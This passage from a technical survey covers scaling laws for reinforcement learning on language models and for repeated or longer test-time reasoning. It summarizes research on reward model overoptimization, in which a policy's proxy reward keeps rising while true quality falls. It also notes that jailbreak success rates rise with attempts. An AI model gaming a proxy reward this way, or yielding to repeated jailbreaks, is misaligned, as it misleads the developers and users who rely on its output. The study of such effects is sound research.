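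Zheng and colleagues connect the reversal to *ray interference*, which Schaul and colleagues analyzed in a very simple case. An agent faces one of two situations and earns a reward only if it picks the right action for that situation. If it succeeds with probability p, the average training update is proportional to p × (1 − p). In supervised learning, where the agent is told the right answer, the update is proportional to 1 − p. At a success rate of 1%, the RL update is a hundred times smaller than the supervised one. If one network handles both situations, learning one can make the agent so much worse at the other that it hardly improves there, and overall progress stalls. Giving each situation its own network removed the problem, as did collecting data with random actions.

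Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings in Checkers and the seed-capturing board game Oware rose steadily with network size and then abruptly fell. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit. Both games usually end with few pieces left, so the same late positions often recur in training. In Oware, the larger networks predicted these positions better but the openings worse, and the largest network's opening predictions improved during training and then lost part of that gain. Better late-game predictions do not make up for worse openings, because search can solve a nearly empty board with little help from the network.

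Zheng and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every RL environment, because the outcome depends on how an environment's rewards interact with the learning algorithm. Their own evidence is thin, consisting of one temporary reversal and a conjecture about its cause. The board games strengthen the argument considerably, because the reversal there came at the largest sizes. A law fitted to the smaller networks would have predicted gains from a larger network just where increasing size began to hurt performance.

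## Reinforcement learning on language models

RL on language models behaves fairly predictably when a program can check the answers. Most of the published scaling laws come from such problems, mainly in mathematics and coding.

Training starts from a pretrained model, usually one that has also been trained on worked examples. The model generates several attempts, called *rollouts*, at each problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An update then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model on the next batch of problems.

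A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores a group of attempts at the same problem. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

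### The sigmoid law

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities, proposes a sigmoid for the share of held-out problems that a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is RL compute and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the steepness of the curve, which was about 1.7 in the team's longest run. With that value, a model has made 24% of its total gain at half the midpoint, 76% at twice the midpoint and 98% at ten times the midpoint.

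Far beyond the midpoint, the sigmoid approaches a power law, and the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). With B at 1.7, doubling the compute removes about 69% of the gap. In pretraining, the 2022 formula implies a compute exponent of 0.155, so a doubling removes only about 10% of the excess loss. The two measures are different, but RL on a fixed set of problems clearly gets close to its limit much sooner, and a developer then has to raise the ceiling to make further gains.

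### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of the problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. For the longest run, they fitted the sigmoid to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The pass rate followed the curve closely. They also accurately extrapolated the results for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

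This is good evidence for the sigmoid, but only over a small range of compute. The forecasts cover factors of 2 and 2.8, compared with 3,800 for Llama 3 and at least 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. The 8-billion-parameter model was also approaching its ceiling, so even a forecast of no change would have been close. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the fit does not show that the law would predict scores on other kinds of tasks.

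The team also compared training recipes, including ones modelled on published work by DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. The recipes had different ceilings, and the team's own combination of existing methods, ScaleRL, had the highest, at 0.61. A given model's ceiling therefore depends on how it is trained.

One of the largest improvements came from numerical precision. One program writes the attempts and another updates the model, and they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training method uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors matter. Using 32-bit numbers for the final layer in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But when Khatri and colleagues removed this fix from the full ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, though the fix still helped Scout. How much the fix helps depends on the rest of the recipe,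 so the 9-point gain can't be added to the gains from other changes.

Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short comparison can make the worse recipe look better. This is the main practical reason for fitting a curve. Other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mostly affected speed. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so the team treated differences in ceiling of less than 0.02 as noise.

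The law applies only to recipes that remain stable. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers were hitting the length limit. A sigmoid fitted to the earlier results would not have predicted this.

### Why short runs can't find the ceiling

Two sigmoids with very different ceilings can look almost the same early on. The table shows two such curves, both starting from zero, with steepnesses of 1 and 0.85.

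| Relative compute | Score if the ceiling is 60% | Score if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 48.0% | 55.7% |
| 64 | 56.5% | 75.7% |

The curves stay within about half a percentage point of each other over the first fourfold increase in compute. A single pass through a 500-question test could not reliably detect a gap that small, because its standard error is nearly 2 points at these scores. At 64 times the compute, the curves are 19 points apart.

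For this reason, several groups fit a *log-linear* law instead, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a study from Berkeley, proves in a simplified model of training that the sigmoid and the log-linear law are both good approximations over a limited range. It then fits both to the first 200 steps of two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and compares their forecasts with the results up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The log-linear forecast was closer for the run on mathematics alone, but the run on mathematics and code levelled off, as a sigmoid predicts, and the log-linear forecast increasingly overestimated its scores. Both forecasts were less reliable on coding and planning tests than on mathematics tests.

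Two runs are too few to choose between the formulas. The straight line is the safer description of a short run because it doesn't require estimating the ceiling, but it doesn't show where the gains will stop.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

The sigmoid law treats the pretrained model as fixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both stages together in chess, where small models are good enough to make experiments practical. They pretrained models on the moves of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters.

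Most of these runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter model had enough data for a sigmoid fit, so the team used a log-linear law:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

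Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score had an absolute value of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models trained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, while parameter count had a weaker effect on the rate of improvement. Pretraining therefore gives RL a better starting point and makes it more productive. Because RL compute has a separate term, models with equal pretraining loss can end up with different abilities, as OpenAI's models did.

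Combining the formula with a Chinchilla-style law for pretraining loss gives the best split of a compute budget between pretraining and RL. The recommended share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the usual optimum for the compute that remained after RL.

These shares also give the relative value of the two stages. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds h points in total and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds g. At the best split, an extra FLOP brings the same gain in either stage, so the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is g / h. An RL share of 20% implies that ten times the pretraining adds four times as many points as ten times the RL, and a share of 28% implies that it adds about 2.6 times as many.

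The law predicted held-out runs well when Shen and colleagues gave it the measured pretraining loss. They have not tested its recommendations at budgets much larger than those in their experiments. The law also applies only to success on a single attempt. In the larger models, RL barely increased the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised it more.

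Some evidence suggests that the pattern holds outside chess. The team used RL on mathematics problems to train 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining on mostly mathematical text. Again, a lower loss predicted a higher score after RL, and longer pretraining predicted faster improvement. But the experiment used only one model size, so it cannot test the advice on how to divide compute.

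### Model size, attempts and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied a much wider range of sizes, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of mathematics problems that a model got wrong and found that it fell as a power of RL compute or data. The exponent depended on model size:

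k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here K_max is the largest possible exponent and N₀ is the model size at which the exponent reaches half of K_max. A model nine times that size reaches 90% of K_max, so making it larger hardly speeds up learning. The gains began to shrink noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps with the same compute.

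A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and the same form of law fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The Llama 3 result is useful replication in another model family, but the prediction extrapolated model size only a little over twofold. The law has no ceiling on accuracy, which seems to contradict the sigmoid. The two probably don't conflict, because the largest Qwen model reached only about 59% on the held-out problems, and either curve can fit the results of a model that is still improving quickly.

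Tan and colleagues found that repeating problems did little harm. They kept the total amount of training fixed and reduced the number of different problems. The results hardly changed with up to 25 passes over the same problems, though the model overfitted at 100. In pretraining, text starts to lose value after about four passes. RL may tolerate more repetition because the model writes new attempts on every pass, so it trains on new text even when the problems repeat.

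Developers also have to choose how many attempts to make at each problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on this question. They divided the total number of attempts as

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems in a batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem and M is the number of updates. As the budget grew, the best n rose and then levelled off. On a set of easier problems, 512 attempts per problem gave the best results at the largest budgets, and even 2,048 brought no further improvement. On hard problems the best number levelled off earlier.

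More attempts help with hard problems partly because the model learns nothing until one succeeds. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a success and 512 have a 99% chance. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts hardly mattered when the total batch size was fixed, but they tried only 8 to 32, so their result is compatible with the rising trend in the newer study. The best number of attempts varied with the model, the difficulty of the problems and the size of the training set, so developers have to measure it again for each set-up.

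For *agents*, which use tools over many steps, the variety of training data matters more than the number of attempts. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of environments an agent works in, tasks it receives, and attempts it makes at each task. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For an 8-billion-parameter model using a Python tool, the fitted exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling each one alone would cut the loss above its floor by about 25%, 16% and 7%.

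He and colleagues found the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of task that they tried. In a separate analysis, they found that most of the benefit of new environments came from entirely new settings, such as a different code repository or website. Each exponent came from only a 32-fold range, and they claim only that the order is general. Even so, the result gives reason for caution about laws that combine everything into "RL compute". Two of their runs used the same number of tokens and FLOPs but differed by 14 percentage points in success rate because one had a better mix of data.

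All these laws predict performance less reliably outside the area of training. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics brought only small gains in coding and science, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that the same mathematics training moved Qwen and Gemma scores in opposite directions on many unrelated tests. A law fitted to mathematics scores may therefore be wrong even about whether scores on another task will rise or fall.

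### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that scaling RL compute improves performance much less than scaling test-time compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, over what appears to be a hundredfold increase in compute. More test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line is half as steep, Ord reasons that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute would then take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

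His readings of the charts support an estimate of that size. Raising scores from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute if the RL line is extended straight, and about 11,000 times as much if it follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%. A later OpenAI chart, which includes o3, shows scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. For that chart, the same two methods give factors of about 7,400 and 4,500.

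The estimate is also fragile because the ratio of the slopes enters as an exponent. The factor would be 1,000 instead of 10,000 if the RL line were two-thirds as steep as the test-time line, and 100 if the lines were equally steep. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, that there are few data points, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see.

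Epoch AI also argues that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's RL line would eliminate the difference that Ord found. However, the comparison between ScaleRL and GRPO used much less compute than OpenAI's training, and OpenAI may already have had a better method than GRPO. The comparison shows that the slope can change a lot, but it doesn't establish the slope for current models.

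Ord's comparisons between models add some support. According to him, o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and matched its performance with about a third of the tokens. He finds a similar difference between o3 and GPT-5, but he has no disclosed figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He suggests another tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern, so this comparison can't confirm the pattern.

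RL compute also can't always be converted into an equivalent amount of test-time compute, because RL lets models solve some tasks that no amount of test-time compute would have solved before. For tasks a model can already solve with enough test-time compute, Epoch AI agrees that adding more of it often seems more efficient than more RL. Much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well, so the two kinds of compute complement each other.

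Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. This combines his 10,000-fold figure with an estimate that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute matches a 10- to 100-fold increase in test-time compute. Across that range, the required increase in RL compute runs from 10,000-fold to 100-million-fold, so the million-fold figure is little more than a guess.

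Ord's argument about compute is stronger. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that after perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, further gains from scaling RL would require large increases in total compute.

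Capabilities kept improving in 2026, though, and most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. That is far too little for a million-fold increase in RL compute, so better methods and training data must have produced much of the improvement. Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence therefore looks too pessimistic, although he may have been right about the slope for o1.

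### What developers have disclosed since

Two companies published RL curves for large models in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear gains on the training problems, both in the success rate on a single attempt and in the rate of at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. The gain in the 16-attempt rate differs from the nearly flat result in chess, though Meta measured it on the training problems.

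Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement over many thousands of training steps for a model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Its charts cover competition mathematics, difficult programming problems and software repair. The model had not been trained on examples of written reasoning before RL began, so the gains did not depend on imitating another reasoning model.

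These reports make it more likely that steady RL gains continue at the scale of commercial models. They are weaker evidence for a law in compute, because Meta, like Microsoft, describes progress in training steps, and the compute per step changes with the length of the answers. Muse Spark first learned to reason for longer, then shortened its reasoning, then lengthened it again. A straight line in steps might therefore bend when plotted against FLOPs. The curves also describe completed training, whereas Khatri and colleagues successfully predicted results that were not part of their fit.

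### When the reward is itself a model

No program can check whether an answer is helpful or well written, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then use its score as the reward. The score only approximates what people want, and enough optimization will produce answers that score well without being good.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Repeatedly asking people would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place as the standard of true quality. The team trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences and optimized language models against them. The smaller model's score kept rising, but true quality rose and then fell. For RL, the change in true quality followed

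R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) True quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At e times that distance, or about 2.7 times, the whole gain has disappeared, and beyond it the model is worse than when it started.

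The team also tested *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. True quality then followed d × (α − β × d), which peaks at half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. They proposed this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell, and α and β changed smoothly with reward model size.

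This law has distance on its horizontal axis instead of compute, but it matters for deciding how much compute to use. Extra RL compute eventually brings no further gain with a reliable checker, whereas with a learned reward it can make the model worse while the measured reward continues to improve. A developer therefore needs a separate measure of quality to know when to stop.

Checkable rewards reduce this problem but do not remove it. A program can pass every test and still contain a bug, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. The sigmoid law would not reveal either fault, because the same kind of checker produces both the reward and the score on held-out problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer changed comparisons of how many problems models could solve.

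## Test-time compute spent on repeated attempts

A language model's answers vary between attempts, so one way to spend more compute on a problem is to have the model attempt it many times. (Another is to let the model reason for longer in a single answer, which needs separate scaling laws.) *Coverage*, or pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. Using the correct answer still requires picking it out, which is easy if a program can check the answers and often very hard otherwise. Coverage is therefore the score that repeated attempts would reach with perfect selection.

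### Coverage over thousands of attempts

The results of AlphaCode, a competitive programming system from 2022, kept improving with more attempts, up to a million per problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this effect systematically across several kinds of task and model. They had Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters make 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets of 128 to 140 problems. Two sets were mathematics questions, one was competitive programming, and one was formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also tested more models on two of these sets and used a fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, which requires fixing real software bugs.

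| Model and benchmark | Attempts | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, MATH (mathematics) | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (programming) | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |

The software result was the most striking because the best system at the time solved 43% of the bugs in one attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

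Coverage c usually rose smoothly with the number of attempts, roughly as

−ln c = a / k^b

where a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. When coverage is high, −ln c is almost the same as the share of problems still unsolved. Brown and colleagues say that the law is less exact than the laws for training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's results on Lean proofs clearly depart from it. Repetition also needs some ability to work with. None of the Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

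### Why the average follows a power law

A power law is surprising here because the failure rate on a single problem should fall exponentially, which is much faster. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that failure rates on individual problems fall exponentially, even though the average over a benchmark follows a power law.

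This happens because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose the per-attempt success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). The table compares this with a benchmark where every problem has a 50% success rate.

| Attempts | Unsolved, if every success rate is 50% | Unsolved, if success rates are spread evenly |
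|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | practically none | 1% |
| 999 | practically none | 0.1% |

After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with success rates well above 1/k, and the unsolved problems are mainly those with rates below 1/k. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share of 1/k of the problems falls below 1/k. More generally, if the share of problems with a success rate below p shrinks as p^b near zero, the average failure rate shrinks as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, the converse, so a power law in attempts implies this distribution of success rates among the hardest problems.

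The exponent b therefore depends on the mix of problem difficulty as well as the model, and it may not carry over to another benchmark. Removing every problem with a success rate below 1% from the even spread would lower the failure rate after 999 attempts from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23 million, and the failure rate would no longer follow a power law.

The exponent also varies between models on the same problems. On 128 MATH problems, it rose from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.370 for the largest, with 12 billion. Halving −ln c takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or about 36 times as many for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

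Attempts to *jailbreak* a model, meaning to get it to comply with a harmful request, do not always follow a power law. For six commercial models, the rate of successful attacks followed the same power-law formula, with exponents from 0.26 to 0.49, but for Llama 3 8B it rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that attackers eventually succeeded with every request they tried on this model, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate. By contrast, problems that a model can never solve limit coverage no matter how many attempts it makes, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out.

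It is not clear how common the power law is. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it appears partly because designers deliberately give benchmarks a wide range of difficulty. They also suspect that researchers are more likely to report a neat power law than a messy curve. If so, published results overstate how often the power law holds.

### Choosing the right answer

Without a reliable checker, most of the gain in coverage is lost. On MATH, the coverage of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing a final answer by taking the most common one, taking the one that a reward model rated highest, and holding a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

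Majority voting levels off because more votes only make the model's most common answer more certain to win. With enough votes, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. Suppose that on one problem a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. A vote over thousands of attempts is then almost always wrong, which is worse than a single attempt, even though coverage is practically 100%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that for small models, a vote over 64 attempts was less accurate than a single attempt on most hard science problems. Neither agreement among a few attempts nor the model's uncertainty about each token identified the problems on which voting would help.

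How well voting works depends on whether a model's wrong answers agree with each other, as well as on its success rate. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), a model gives 20 answers, 8 of them right, and the vote counts 9 of the 20, chosen at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

Accuracy can even rise and then fall as votes are added, a result that *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits to Chen and colleagues. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly in one half of a test and a 40% chance in the other half. Accuracy is 62.5% with one vote and 64.6% with three, but it then declines towards 50%, because accuracy on the easier half soon nears 100% while accuracy on the harder half keeps falling towards zero.

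A checker that makes mistakes puts a ceiling on the score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a checker that accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, where the final answer is a random choice among those accepted. With N attempts, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a = τp is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. With unlimited attempts this approaches a / s. The table gives that ceiling for a checker that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones.

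| Success rate of one attempt | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

This is a serious problem for the coverage law, because the gains at large k come from problems with success rates near 1/k. To benefit from 1,000 attempts, a developer needs a checker that wrongly accepts far fewer than one answer in 1,000. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-marked mathematics answers that a checker had accepted. As expected, the more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

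A wrong answer can also do more harm than a right one does good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calculated that if the harm is ten times the benefit, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models it considered.

Even programs that check code are imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same code, though leaving those problems out did not change the trend. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the benchmark itself lists as correct. Better checkers for mathematics seem possible. When the team read the reasoning behind 105 of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers to school mathematics problems, over 90% of it was sound, so a good checker would have sound reasoning to recognize.

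### Forecasting coverage from a few attempts

Making 10,000 attempts at every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict coverage from far fewer. The obvious method is to fit a straight line to −ln c on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this often predicts coverage above 100%. One problem is that every point on the curve comes from the same attempts, so the points' errors are not independent. Another is that the curve may not follow its final power law until k is large.

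Estimating the spread of problem difficulty first works better. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting problems into bins by their measured success rates. In simulated data with a known exponent, their method's error was about a tenth of the straight line's. Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning exaggerates the number of very hard problems, so it underestimates coverage at large k. They instead assumed that success rates follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two constants, α and β, and fitted it directly to the number of successes on each problem. Coverage is then

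1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. At large k the failure rate falls as k^(−α). With α and β both equal to 1, success rates are spread evenly and the failure rate is 1/(k + 1), as before.

They also gave most of the attempts to the hardest problems, which determine coverage at large k, by assigning each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. They tested the method on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, and gave each forecasting method a total of 10,000 attempts, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem. Their forecasts came closest to the true coverage across models and datasets. On the real data, they could not separate the benefit of choosing hard problems from the benefit of the better fit. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses a similar idea to estimate the exponent, dropping each problem once the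 model has solved it.

These forecasts still depend on an assumption about problems that no one has seen the model solve. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n attempts per problem cannot in general determine coverage beyond n, however many problems there are. For example, a score of 50% with one attempt per problem is consistent with two different cases. If every problem has a success rate of 50%, a second attempt raises coverage to 75%. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, a second attempt adds nothing.

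Kazdan and colleagues could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000, and they note that leading AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Their method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply when a model learns from its earlier failures.

### Training a model for repeated attempts

A small model can make more attempts than a large one with the same compute, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. Brown and colleagues found that, with equal test-time compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on both sets of mathematics questions, while the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

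Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how to train a model whose developer already plans to use repeated attempts. Sardana and colleagues had shown that heavy use favours small models trained past the usual optimum, but they counted only the cost of use and not the benefit of trying again. The new law adds a term for attempts to the joint law for model size and data:

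L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

L is now the negative logarithm of the chance of solving a question in k attempts, averaged over questions. Training costs 6ND FLOPs, and k attempts cost 2Nk for each token of the answer. With a fixed test-time budget C_test, k = C_test / (2N), so a larger model gets fewer attempts. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, as before, gives

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β + γ × G / k^γ

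The last term is new. It makes the right-hand side larger, so the best model is smaller and trains on more text.

The team fitted two laws to 85 models from the study by Porian and colleagues: this one and a second that predicts accuracy using a beta distribution. They then trained 21 new models on much more text relative to their size. The first law's predictions for these models were off by 2.8% on average and the second's by 8.4%. Both laws predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

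They also compared the best of the new models with the best of the conventionally trained ones on eight simple tasks. Every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and a test-time budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, enough for 27 attempts by a model with 37 million parameters but only one by a model with 901 million.

| Task | Trained past the optimum | Trained conventionally |
|---|---|---|
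| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.2% (611 million) |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The smaller models performed best on all eight tasks, and the 37-million-parameter model was the best on six. At this budget, it trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20. The best models on the other two tasks trained on about 600 and 190 tokens per parameter. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, although the recommended ratio became somewhat less extreme.

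The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the shift is much less certain. No model had more than 901 million parameters, and on some tasks even the best models almost never succeeded. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOPs of training, about 400,000 times their largest budget. The first law also gives every model the same exponent for extra attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the Pythia results, where the exponent nearly doubled between the smallest model and the largest. The law predicts coverage, so it is a useful guide only where a checker can find the one right answer among many attempts. A developer who followed it but used majority voting could end up with a weaker model and little benefit from the extra attempts.

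## Test-time compute spent on longer reasoning

A model can also spend more compute on a single attempt by writing a longer chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI drew wide attention to this approach with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* plots o1's AIME scores against test-time compute on a logarithmic scale. The scores lie roughly on a straight line, rising about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 9 points per doubling. Ord used this chart to compare test-time compute with RL compute.

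The trend cannot continue much further, because another tenfold increase in compute would take the score to 110%. The chart is also weak evidence for a scaling law, because it covers only one test in one subject and its compute axis has no numbers, so other groups cannot check the slope.

Earlier in 2024, Snell and colleagues argued that on many tasks, extra test-time compute can help more than a larger model. For the same compute, a model with 8 billion parameters can write about four times as many tokens as one with 32 billion. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) tested 19 open models on five sets of mathematics and science questions, with one answer per question. By reasoning for longer, some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched the accuracy of models with over 30 billion while still using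 less compute.

Across the 19 models, accuracy rose quickly with the logarithm of compute and then levelled off, sooner on school mathematics than on competition problems or graduate-level science. But most points on these curves come from different models, so the curves mix the effect of longer reasoning with differences in model quality. Suppose one model scores 50% using 5,000 tokens per question and another scores 60% using 20,000. The second may be the better model, or the first might also reach 60% if it used 20,000 tokens. Telling these explanations apart requires testing both models at the same reasoning lengths.

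### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

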